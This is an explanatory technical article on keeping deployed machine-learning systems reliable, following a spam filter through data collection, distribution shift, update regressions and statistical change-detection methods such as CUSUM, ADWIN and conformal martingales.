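# Keeping deployed machine-learning systems reliable: drift, monitoring, retraining and component interactions

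## How a model's reliability can change after it is built

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect data, pair each item with the answer they want, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match theirs well enough. Banks use such models to score loans, hospitals to flag patients at risk, app stores to rank apps, and mail providers to filter spam. A model is deployed once it serves real users, and it is reliable if it still does its job about as well as it did when its makers tested it.

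A model that is reliable when it is built may not stay reliable. Its inputs may change, or engineers may alter the model or the code around it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time while the model is running. Neither term covers a faulty software release, which can do just as much damage.

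Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divided a model's life into four stages: data management, learning, verification and deployment. Deployment includes monitoring and updating the model as well as releasing it. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2020), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, sorted published accounts of real deployments by the same stages and found that practitioners reported problems at every one. They did not try to rank the problems, so their survey shows where things go wrong but not how often. A spam filter is a convenient example to follow through the stages because its purpose is familiar and spammers actively try to evade it.

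### Building and testing the filter

A mail provider building a spam filter needs a sample of mail, and samples differ widely. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from the early 2000s, noted that the share of spam in researchers' datasets ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%. Some of that variation may be real, since the amount of spam an address receives depends on how long it has been public and on upstream filtering. A provider that samples only its own employees' mail will get a filter suited to employees' mail. Data can also go missing by accident. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a collection of advice from Google, describes a data pipeline that dropped older posts because it supplied a page that showed only fresh ones. Engineers copied the pipeline for a different page, where older posts still mattered, and the copy dropped them too.

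Labels are the right answers attached to each message. The easiest way to collect them is the "report spam" button, but users can report only what they see. If the existing filter blocks 75% of spam and the provider learns from reports on the rest, its new training data will lack the spam that the old filter caught. Zinkevich suggests letting a random 1% of traffic through unfiltered and learning from that. The filter then still blocks at least 74% of spam, and it hasn't skewed the sample. He concedes that the trade-off is worse for a filter that blocks 95% or more. This problem is a small example of a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data that later train it. Labels can also be wrong. Paleyes and colleagues cite work on network traffic in which automatic labelling tools had error rates of almost 100% for certain applications.

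To train a spam filter, engineers turn each message into features, such as the number of links or the age of the sender's domain. In *TFX*, an account of Google's platform for building and serving models, Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017) warn that training data can accidentally include the label. This would happen if one of the filter's features recorded whether the message had ended up in the junk folder. The mistake is hard to catch by testing because the model would score very well in tests, then fail in use, where that information does not yet exist.

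Engineers usually test a spam filter on a randomly chosen part of the data that they held back from training. This makes the test too easy, because messages from a single spam campaign end up in both the training and test data. Zinkevich advises engineers who train on data up to 5 January to test on data from 6 January onwards, and to expect a somewhat lower score. A filter can also have a good overall score but do badly for a small group, so Baylor and colleagues' platform computes results for separate slices of the data, such as one country.

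### Release and training-serving skew

At release, the filter moves from a training system that reads stored data to a serving system that must classify each message as it arrives. Training-serving skew here means that the two systems compute the same feature differently. For the feature "messages this sender sent today", for example, the training system counts 5,000 in the finished day's log, while the serving system counts 40 at nine in the morning. The model was trained on full-day counts but now receives a partial one, and no error message appears. Zinkevich uses the term more broadly, for any gap between performance in training and in serving, including gaps caused by changing data or feedback loops.

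The best documented case comes from the Google Play app store. Baylor and colleagues report that engineers compared serving logs and training data from the same day and found a few features that were always present in training and always missing from the logs. They removed this skew and tested the change in an A/B experiment, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Installs from the store's main page rose by 2%. Because the experiment isolated the fix, this increase is good evidence for the size of the harm. The standard precaution is to train on features saved exactly as the serving system computed them.

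Some release faults are noticed quickly. For example, a model trained with a newer version of a software library than the serving system uses may not run at all. Faults that don't stop the model from running last longer. When an input goes stale, the model keeps producing plausible answers while its quality gradually declines. Zinkevich reports that refreshing a data table at Google Play that nobody had updated for six months raised the install rate by 2%.

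### Three ways the data can shift

Now the filter is in use and the mail begins to change. Write *x* for a message's features and *y* for the right answer, spam or legitimate. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the mix of messages, and P(y|x) is the probability that a message with features *x* is spam. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, if the provider signs up a university, much more of its mail will be about seminars, but what counts as spam won't change. In concept change, the right answer for the same input changes, and so does P(y|x). For example, a customer may want a shop's newsletter in December but consider it spam in March.

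To describe label shift, we split the same joint distribution the other way, as P(y) P(x|y). P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. In a spam filter, this means that spam becomes more or less frequent, but spam and legitimate messages each look the same as before. P(y) can change quickly. Fawcett cites one man's mailbox in which the daily share of spam ranged from 0.32 to 0.9 within a month.

Label shift can also change P(y|x) for ambiguous messages, purely because the base rate changes. Suppose a phrase occurs in 10% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. A message with that phrase is spam with probability 0.48 when 32% of mail is spam, and 0.95 when 90% is. The best choice of filter can change as well. Fawcett argues that blocking a legitimate message is usually far worse than letting spam through, so suppose we give each missed spam message a penalty of 1 and each blocked legitimate message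 a penalty of 10. A strict filter misses 5% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail, while a lenient one misses 15% and blocks 0.2%. With 32% spam, the lenient filter is better, with a total penalty of 6.2 per hundred messages against 8.4 for the strict one. With 90% spam, the strict filter is better, with 5.5 against 13.7.

Usage of these terms varies a lot. Paleyes and colleagues call any change in P(x,y) "concept drift", which takes in all three.

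Real spam mixes these kinds of drift. In an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that words such as "free" and "click" recurred through the year, "christmas" surged near its end, and "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in the same week with a money-transfer scam. Before that scam, "nigeria" had not been a strong sign of spam. Spammers also react to filters, by writing "v.ia.g.ra" or padding messages with ordinary words. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) distinguishes such adversarial drift from ordinary drift in three ways: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the model in use, and its purpose is to defeat that model. Whether adversarial drift looks like covariate shift or a change in P(y|x) depends on the filter's features. A deliberate misspelling looks like covariate shift, because it is a new input whose correct label was never in doubt. Padding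 changes P(y|x) for a filter that only counts words, because the same word counts now indicate a different probability of spam.

### A worked example

Suppose the filter is right on 95% of messages of type A, perhaps personal mail, and on 80% of type B, perhaps commercial mail. Its total accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

- 80% A and 20% B: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%
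- 40% A and 60% B: 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 80% = 86%
- 80% A and 20% B, but accuracy on A down to 85%: 0.80 × 85% + 0.20 × 80% = 84%

The second line shows covariate shift. The correct answers and the filter's accuracy on each type are unchanged, but more of the mail is now the type that the filter classifies less accurately. An operator who can tell A from B could anticipate this by counting the messages of each type, without knowing any of the correct answers, and could even calculate the 86% in advance.

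In the third line, the loss is larger even though the inputs look the same as before. Users may have changed their minds about what they want, which is concept change, or a faulty update may have damaged the filter. Counting messages would not reveal either problem, so detecting them would require correct labels or complaints.

### What an operator can watch

Online monitoring is continuous measurement of a system while it serves users. Data quality is the easiest thing to measure, which means checking whether features arrive and have the right format and range. Zinkevich gives the example of a feature that was present in 90% of cases and suddenly drops to 60%. The next easiest things to measure are the inputs, such as the mix of A and B, and the outputs, such as the share of mail that the filter blocks. All of these measurements are available immediately. But a jump in blocked mail might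 mean a broken filter or a large spam campaign, and you can't tell which from the count alone.

Operators most want to know how often a model is wrong, but measuring this requires labels, which arrive late. Label delay is the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. A user may report a spam message within minutes but find a legitimate one in the junk folder weeks later, or never. The early reports are therefore mostly about missed spam, and an error rate based on them will be too low for a filter that blocks too much legitimate mail. Operators can attach a drift detector, a rule that raises an alarm when a stream of data or errors appears to have changed, to any of these measurements, but a detector that monitors errors has to wait for the labels.

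A model's effects on users are also distinct from its performance. Paleyes and colleagues report that Booking.com, after deploying 150 models, found that better model performance often brought no gain for the business, partly because the models were optimized for proxies such as clicks. For a mail provider, the effects on users include missing appointments, losing trust in the filter and checking the junk folder every day.

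### Retraining and other updates

Retraining means fitting all or part of the model again on newer data. Zinkevich thinks any learned spam model needs it at least daily. But engineers can also change a filter's behaviour without retraining. They can adjust the threshold, the probability above which the filter blocks a message. They can edit hand-written rules or other code, or move the system to different hardware. If the filter uses a language model, they can reword the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each message. The difference matters when something breaks, because retraining on newer data will not fix a bad rule.

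Microsoft had two such failures in 2026. An updated rule about web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing, quarantined legitimate mail in its Exchange Online service from 5 to 12 February, according to the company's notice to users, *EX1227432* (2026). In November, an update to spam rules made Microsoft's servers reject legitimate messages to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses. Complaints began around 6 November, and service recovered on the 9th after a rollback to the earlier version, as Mynavi News reported in *Microsoft、Outlook.com宛てメールが届かない不具合を修正 迷惑メール判定の誤りが原因* (2026). Although senders got error notices, this was an extreme case of label delay because recipients got nothing and, as Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* points out, had no way to find mail that never reached them.

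Both cases are update regressions, in which something that worked before an update failed after it. In April 2025, Exchange Online marked legitimate mail from Adobe as spam for two days. Microsoft attributed the error to a machine-learning model that had classified the messages as too similar to spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. A user would have seen much the same thing in February 2026, when legitimate mail was also held back, but a different part was at fault.

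An update can also do harm without a software error. Paleyes and colleagues describe research on people who work with a model's advice and have learned when to trust it. If a new version is more accurate but makes different mistakes, the person and model together can perform worse than before.

### Components and interaction failures

The filter's model is one component of a mail system. A component is any part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a model, a data query, a prompt, a router that decides where requests go, or a human reviewer. An interaction failure is a system failure that arises from how components affect one another and that testing each component alone would miss.

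For 4 hours and 53 minutes on 24 January 2026, many Gmail messages reached users with a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned them. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces the problem to a temporary error in a component that analyses incoming mail. Another mechanism retried the failed requests, as designed, and the retries multiplied until they overloaded the spam-checking services. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after ten minutes, so most of the incident was spent on repair. The engineers added capacity, switched off some functions and changed the retry logic. None of the fixes Google describes involved retraining, and a test of the spam model on stored messages would have found nothing wrong with it.

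The evidence on these problems is of several kinds. Theory gives guarantees under stated assumptions, and controlled experiments compare methods under conditions researchers choose. Tests on later data show the effects of changes that really happened, but only studying a model in live use also shows how people respond to it. Engineers' accounts, incident reports and studies of whole systems come closest to failures like Gmail's, but they usually cannot establish how common such failures are.

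## Theory: detecting a change when correct answers are known

Suppose a mail provider eventually learns the correct label of every message its filter has classified. It can then record a one for each error and a zero for each correct classification, and use this sequence to detect when the error rate has gone up. Even when the error rate hasn't changed, a filter will sometimes make several errors close together by chance, so raising an alarm after the first few errors will produce many false alarms. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves a broken filter running for longer. This trade-off applies to every detector. We can use theory to calculate the shortest possible delay for a given limit on false alarms, and to identify which detectors come close to it.

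Statisticians usually measure how well a detector avoids false alarms by its average run length, or mean time to a false alarm. This is the average number of observations before the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. The operator has to state how the observations behave before the change and how they will behave after it. For each observation, CUSUM adds a log-likelihood ratio to a running sum. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observation is under the new behaviour than under the old. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it:

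S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio of observation t)

The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h.

If the filter normally gets 5% of messages wrong and the operator wants to catch a rise to 15%, an error is three times as probable after the change, so each error adds ln(0.15/0.05), or about 1.10. A correct answer is slightly less probable, so it adds ln(0.85/0.95), or about −0.11. Roughly ten correct answers cancel one error. Before the change, the terms average −0.05, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards, the sum rises on average by 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07 per prediction.

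The delay is roughly h divided by 0.07, which is about 98 labelled predictions when h = ln 1,000 (6.9) and about 164 when h = ln 100,000 (11.5). The mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h, so it is at least 1,000 predictions with the lower threshold and 100,000 with the higher one. Raising this minimum a hundredfold adds only about 66 predictions to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the minimum.

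If the provider labels 1,000 messages a day, the lower threshold guarantees an average of only one day between false alarms, and the higher one guarantees 100 days. With either threshold, the detection delay is a few hours. If every label arrives 30 days late, the alarm also comes 30 days later. By then the filter has handled another 30,000 messages and made about 3,000 more errors than it would have at the old rate. The lower threshold would shorten the delay by only about an hour and a half. With labels that late, the operator should choose the higher threshold and work on getting some labels sooner.

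The e^h bound follows from treating CUSUM as a procedure that starts a new test at every observation and stops when any test raises an alarm. The two are equivalent because S_t equals the largest total log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting points, or zero if they are all negative. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the combined procedure has a mean time to false alarm of at least 1/δ, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. For CUSUM, δ is e^−h, so the mean time to false alarm is at least e^h.

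Lorden also defined the sense in which CUSUM is optimal. Among detectors whose mean time to a false alarm is at least some number γ, the best is the one with the smallest average delay in the worst case, over all possible change times and all possible observations before the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches this minimum as γ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM attains the minimum exactly, according to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Both results assume independent observations with known distributions before and after the change.

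The best detector depends on the criterion. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios from all starting points, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. It minimises the average delay for a change in the distant future, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains. The Shewhart test looks at one observation at a time, and *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) proves that it is the best rule for catching a change on the first observation after it. On the spam filter's stream, a Shewhart test would be useless because it would raise an alarm at every error or at none. No procedure minimises the average delay for every change time, so an operator has to decide which changes matter most.

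CUSUM can miss a change smaller than the one it was designed for. A sum designed for a rise to 15% climbs on average only if the error rate exceeds about 9%, so a rise from 5% to 8% could go unnoticed for a very long time. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, studied detectors that aren't given the two distributions. They proved that the delay is at least about ln γ divided by a measure of how far the new distribution lies from the nearest possible old one, and that a detector can match this bound when it monitors the mean of a bounded quantity, such as an error rate. If the operator knows only that the old error rate was at most 5%, the nearest possibility is 5% itself, and the divisor for a rise to 15% is still 0.07. To a first approximation, not knowing the new error rate adds no delay. But this result is for very large γ, and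 at ordinary thresholds the extra delay may be noticeable.

Independence is harder to ensure. Seven errors in a row take the sum from zero past ln 1,000. If errors are independent and occur 5% of the time, the chance that seven given messages are all errors is less than one in a billion. But one new spam campaign can easily produce seven misses in a row, and the e^h bound doesn't cover that case.

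### Detectors that learn the old error rate from the stream

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, needs no error rates in advance. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for models that receive the correct answer after each prediction. It works as follows:

1. After prediction i, compute the share of errors so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
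2. Whenever p_i + s_i is lower than ever before, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving examples.
4. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the examples saved since the warning. If the error falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

The method needs a waiting period because a correct first answer would permanently set both minima to zero. Its normal approximation also assumes more than 30 examples.

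DDM averages over all predictions since its last reset, so a long period of low error delays detection. Suppose the filter's error rate is exactly 5% for 1,000 predictions and then exactly 15%. DDM declares drift about 157 predictions after the change. If the low-error period lasts 10,000 predictions instead, the delay is about 450. DDM also has no proven bound on false alarms. Gama and colleagues attach confidence levels of 95% and 99% to the warning and drift levels, but those figures apply to a single check, and DDM checks after every prediction.

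ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, discards old results when they no longer match recent ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from having to guess how fast their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results. After each new result, it considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It then compares the difference between the two averages with

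ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

If any split shows a difference of at least ε_cut, ADWIN drops the oldest results until no split does, and this shrinking of the window serves as the alarm.

ADWIN's guarantees assume independent values between 0 and 1. If the mean has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step with probability at most δ. If the means of the older and newer parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ.

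In the spam example, with δ = 5%, ADWIN needs about 1,580 predictions at the new rate to detect the change if it has seen 1,000 at the old rate, but only about 730 if it has seen 10,000. A longer history helps because it gives a more precise estimate of the old average. Both delays are many times longer than CUSUM's, partly because the formula has to hold for every distribution of values between 0 and 1. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version that uses the observed variance and reacts sooner when errors are rare. The false-alarm bound applies to each step separately, so a 5% bound would permit 50 false alarms a day on a service with 1,000 labelled predictions a day.

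### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Running an ordinary significance test every day, as many operators would, makes a false alarm increasingly likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. With fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%, and the expected number in a year is about 18. If each test instead uses all the data so far, the total risk still grows, but more slowly, because successive tests share data.

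Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the overlapping case. They drew streams of up to 1,000 zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6, and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound on the mean that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong in 10% of streams when they checked it once per stream, but when they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

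The textbook remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests. An operator might give half of it to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, but then the tenth test gets less than a thousandth. In the same simulations, a bound corrected with these halving shares did not tighten as more data arrived. Shares that shrink more slowly worked better, though the bound was still looser than one designed for continuous checking. The correction is more conservative than necessary because it does not account for how much data the tests share.

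Sequential methods avoid the problem by accumulating evidence that stays valid however often someone looks at it. Suppose a gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that the filter has got worse. Each error multiplies the fortune by 3 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.895, which are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example. While the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, apart from rounding, so the game is fair. A fortune that changes only through fair bets is called a martingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has a chance of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. If the alarm goes off when the fortune reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system, even if the operator checks every minute.

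This guarantee is stronger than a long average run length, which still allows a false alarm to be certain eventually. It also makes detection slower, because the gambler's losses accumulate while the filter is working well, whereas CUSUM's sum never falls below zero. After 1,000 predictions at the old rate, the logarithm of the fortune is about −51. Reaching a fortune of 1,000 from there takes about 820 predictions at the new rate, compared with 98 for CUSUM.

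Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, shorten the delay by splitting the initial fortune among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler waits until then to bet, so whoever starts just after the change hasn't lost anything. Later gamblers get smaller stakes, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change instead of in proportion to it. Liu and colleagues also prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, any detector's delay for changes around time t must sometimes be of the order of ln(t/α) divided by the same 0.07. With α = 5%, this comes to 141 predictions when t is 1,000 and 207 when t is 100,000.

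The average run length is probably good enough for a mail filter, where engineers investigate each alarm and restart the detector. The lifetime guarantee is worth its extra delay when even one false alarm would be expensive, for example if it took a product off the market.

### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

The gambler in the example knew that the old error rate was 5% and bet on a rise to 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas need neither number. They track the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, which for a spam filter could simply be its error rate. From labelled data like the training data they calculate an upper confidence bound on the original risk. As live labels arrive, they calculate a lower bound on the live risk from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. The alarm goes off when

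lower bound on live risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

The tolerance separates harmful from benign shifts. If the live risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The loss must be bounded and the observations independent, but they need not come from the same distribution, and labels may arrive late. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples gave an upper bound on the original risk about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With that margin, a filter with a measured error of 5% and a tolerance of 5 points would trigger an alarm only when the lower bound on its live error passed 12.5%.

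A test of this kind can raise no alarm even when the data have visibly shifted. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones, with the tolerance set at 10 points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the network's performance, although that is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a person. A detector that responds to any change in the images would have raised an alarm for the other distortions too.

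When the data keep drifting, however, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If a filter runs at 5% error for 10,000 predictions and then worsens to 15%, its average error takes another 10,000 predictions to reach 10%. Restarting the test at every observation avoids this lag, but then the method guarantees only that the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts, and the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

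Recent theory extends restarting to cases where the distributions are unknown. An e-process is a measure of evidence that, like the gambler's fortune, averages at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop, provided nothing has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a version of Shiryaev-Roberts that starts a new e-process at every observation and adds them up. Raising an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b gives a mean time to false alarm of at least b, a result that *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) attributes to Shin and colleagues.

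### Conformal test martingales

A gambler can also bet on how unusual each new example is. A conformal method gives each example a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer. It then ranks the new score among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a p-value between 0 and 1. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly over that range, so nobody can profit on average by betting that they will be high or low. A conformal test martingale is the fortune of a gambler who makes these bets. By Ville's result, its chance of ever reaching c is at most 1/c if the examples are exchangeable.

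A plain conformal martingale may raise an alarm for any change in the data, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for mild covariate shift by weighting earlier examples so that their inputs resemble the current ones. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone to detect when to start adjusting. If both martingales raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for, whereas concept change is more likely if only the weighted one does.

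The weighted martingale has the same 1/c bound, and a Shiryaev-Roberts version has a mean time to false alarm of at least c. "No change" means that the relation between inputs and answers is the same as before and that the estimated weights are correct, so bad weights can also set off an alarm. The general theorem also needs an assumption that Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency, which means that each new example may depend on which examples came before but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this assumption, which made the theorem false as stated. The correction doesn't affect the covariate-shift monitor, which satisfies the assumption automatically.

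With the chance of a false alarm set at 1%, conformal martingales detected concept change on three datasets after an average of 115 to 192 observations, compared with 475 to 813 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk-tracking method. However, conformal martingales only have to show that the data have changed, whereas the risk-tracking method has to show that the model is doing worse.

If new examples join the pool that a conformal martingale uses for ranking, the pool fills up with changed examples after a change, and further ones stop looking strange. Comparing every example with the same fixed reference set prevents this, but then the p-values are no longer independent. For example, if the reference set is a single score and nothing has changed, the first new score has an even chance of being higher. If it is higher, the reference score was probably low, and the chance that the next new score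 is also higher rises to 2/3. A gambler could use this pattern to make money even though nothing had changed.

Two recent methods deal with this dependence. Shaer and colleagues (2026) charge the gambler a fee on every bet to cover the error in the reference set, and Liu and colleagues build on their method. The fee keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α only if the reference set is a reasonably typical sample. If α and the chance of an untypical sample are both 5%, the total chance of a false alarm could be almost 10%. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, instead calculate the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ones and use it to make the bets fair again. Their method's total chance of a false alarm is at most α for any distribution, provided that all observations are independent and identically distributed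 when nothing has changed. They also prove that, with a fixed reference set, no method that works for every distribution can exceed a certain chance of detecting a given change, however long it runs.

Some monitors use a fixed reference set without such a correction. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one for models that screen content for safety. The paper reports the monitor's measured false-alarm rate on unchanged streams and states that no bound on it has been proved. With 50 such streams, a true rate of 5% per stream would still be plausible even if none had produced an alarm.

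*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a problem with models that keep learning while in use. The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeable scores, but such a model can change its own scores even if the incoming data stay the same.

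## Theory: what can be learned without correct answers

A mail provider may wait weeks for labels, and a bank that predicts loan defaults may wait years. Until the labels arrive, the operator has only the model's inputs and outputs. These are enough to show that the data have changed, but to tell whether the model has become less accurate, the operator must assume something about the kind of change.

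### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test compares a sample of old data with a sample of new data. It gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the score that a spam filter gives each message. For every score, the operator calculates the shares of old and new messages that fall below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 messages in each sample, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, while with 100 in each, the gap has to exceed about 19 points. Checking a filter with 200 features would take 200 tests and a correction for running that many. Even then, the tests would miss a change in how features combine, for example if links and unfamiliar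 senders are each as common as before but now usually occur in the same message.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole messages. It uses a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two messages are:

MMD² = (average similarity of two old messages) + (average similarity of two new messages) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new message)

If nothing has changed, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and MMD² is close to zero. To estimate how large MMD² can get by chance, the operator repeatedly shuffles the messages between the two samples and recalculates it. The test can't detect a change that the kernel doesn't capture, so some versions learn the kernel from the data.

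A third method is to train a separate classifier to tell old messages from new ones, then test it on messages it hasn't seen. If the two distributions are the same, it can do no better than a coin toss. If it gets 540 out of 1,000 right, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about 0.6%. The operator can also look at the messages the classifier most confidently labels as new, which may give a clue to the cause.

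All three methods work on the model's outputs as well as its inputs. Testing the outputs avoids alarms about features the model doesn't use, but can miss changes that cancel out in the score.

### Why a significant change may be harmless

Suppose a provider compares 100,000 old messages with 100,000 new ones and finds that the mean of one feature has moved by 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error is √(2/100,000), or about 0.0045 standard deviations, so z is about 4.5. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. Yet the shift may not affect accuracy. Even if the feature were the filter's own score, and normally distributed, the share of mail the filter blocks would change by at most 0.8 percentage points.

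With only 100 messages in each sample, a shift ten times as large gives a z of 1.4, which isn't significant. Statistical significance therefore depends on the amount of traffic as well as the size of the shift, and a busy service will have significant shifts almost every day.

Ignoring shifts below a minimum size would reduce the number of alarms, but the size of a shift is also a poor guide to harm. When the share of commercial mail in the earlier example rose from 20% to 60%, the filter's accuracy fell by 6 points because it was less accurate on commercial mail. If it had been equally accurate on both types, the same shift would not have changed its overall accuracy.

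### The impossibility argument

Suppose that newsletters make up 10% of the mail and the filter lets them all through. The recipients may still want them, or may have come to regard them as spam. The messages and the filter's outputs are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is also the same, but the filter's accuracy is ten percentage points lower in the second case. An accuracy estimate that is correct in one case is therefore ten points off in the other, and collecting more unlabelled mail doesn't help.

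A few labels do help. Asking a handful of recipients about the newsletters would probably answer the question. Labels for 200 randomly chosen messages are enough to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within roughly 3 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses two worlds of this kind to prove a result about a related task, training a classifier for new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. The data are evenly spaced points on a line. The old data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0. The new data contain only the even-numbered points, whose true labels are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. Whatever classifier an algorithm produces, its error rates on the new data in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

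Both worlds meet two conditions that might seem reassuring. The odd and even points alternate so closely that any interval contains almost the same share of the old data as of the new. The covariate shift assumption, that the same input keeps the same answer, also holds, because no point occurs in both datasets. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the same input rarely turns up in both samples in realistic problems either. Two emails are seldom identical, so there is little chance to check whether the answer for a given email has changed.

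Earlier work had shown that learning succeeds if the old and new inputs are similar and some classifier of the kind being trained is accurate on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither condition is enough alone, even under covariate shift. The second condition is difficult for an operator to check because it depends on the new labels, which are missing. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of it can be unlabelled.

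*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument to estimating accuracy. Suppose an operator knows the exact distribution of inputs and answers in the old data, and of inputs in the new data. The operator can still determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if their assumptions leave exactly one possibility for P(y|x) in that data. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not.

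### What particular assumptions make possible

A crude spam filter might block every message that contains a shortened web link. In the old labelled data, 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail had such a link. Spam made up 5% of the mail, so the filter misclassified 10% of all messages. It blocked 14% of messages then and blocks 26% now.

Under label shift, spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before, so the filter still catches 90% of spam and still blocks 10% of legitimate mail. If π is the new share of spam, then

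0.26 = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π), so π = (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20

Spam has risen from 5% to 20% of the mail, and the filter's error rate is still 10%. With more than two classes, the operator solves the same kind of equation using a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class.

Under covariate shift, by contrast, a message with a shortened link is still spam 32% of the time, and a message without one is still spam 0.6% of the time. Spam then makes up only about 9% of the mail, and the error rate has risen to 18%. Garg and colleagues generalize this to data from a mixture of two normal distributions, proving that a method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa, even though the inputs are the same in both cases.

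An operator who relies on label shift should check how much sampling error affects the estimate. With 1,000 messages, the 20% estimate has a margin of about 3 points either way. If the filter caught only 55% of spam and blocked 45% of legitimate mail, the margin would be about 31 points, because the divisor would be 0.10 instead of 0.80. The label-shift assumption can also fail. If spammers have changed tactics and only 60% of spam now has a shortened link, a blocking rate of 26% means that 32% of the mail is spam, not 20%. Such a failure can sometimes be detected from the data. For example, a blocking rate of 5% would give a negative share of spam, so something other than the share of spam must have changed.

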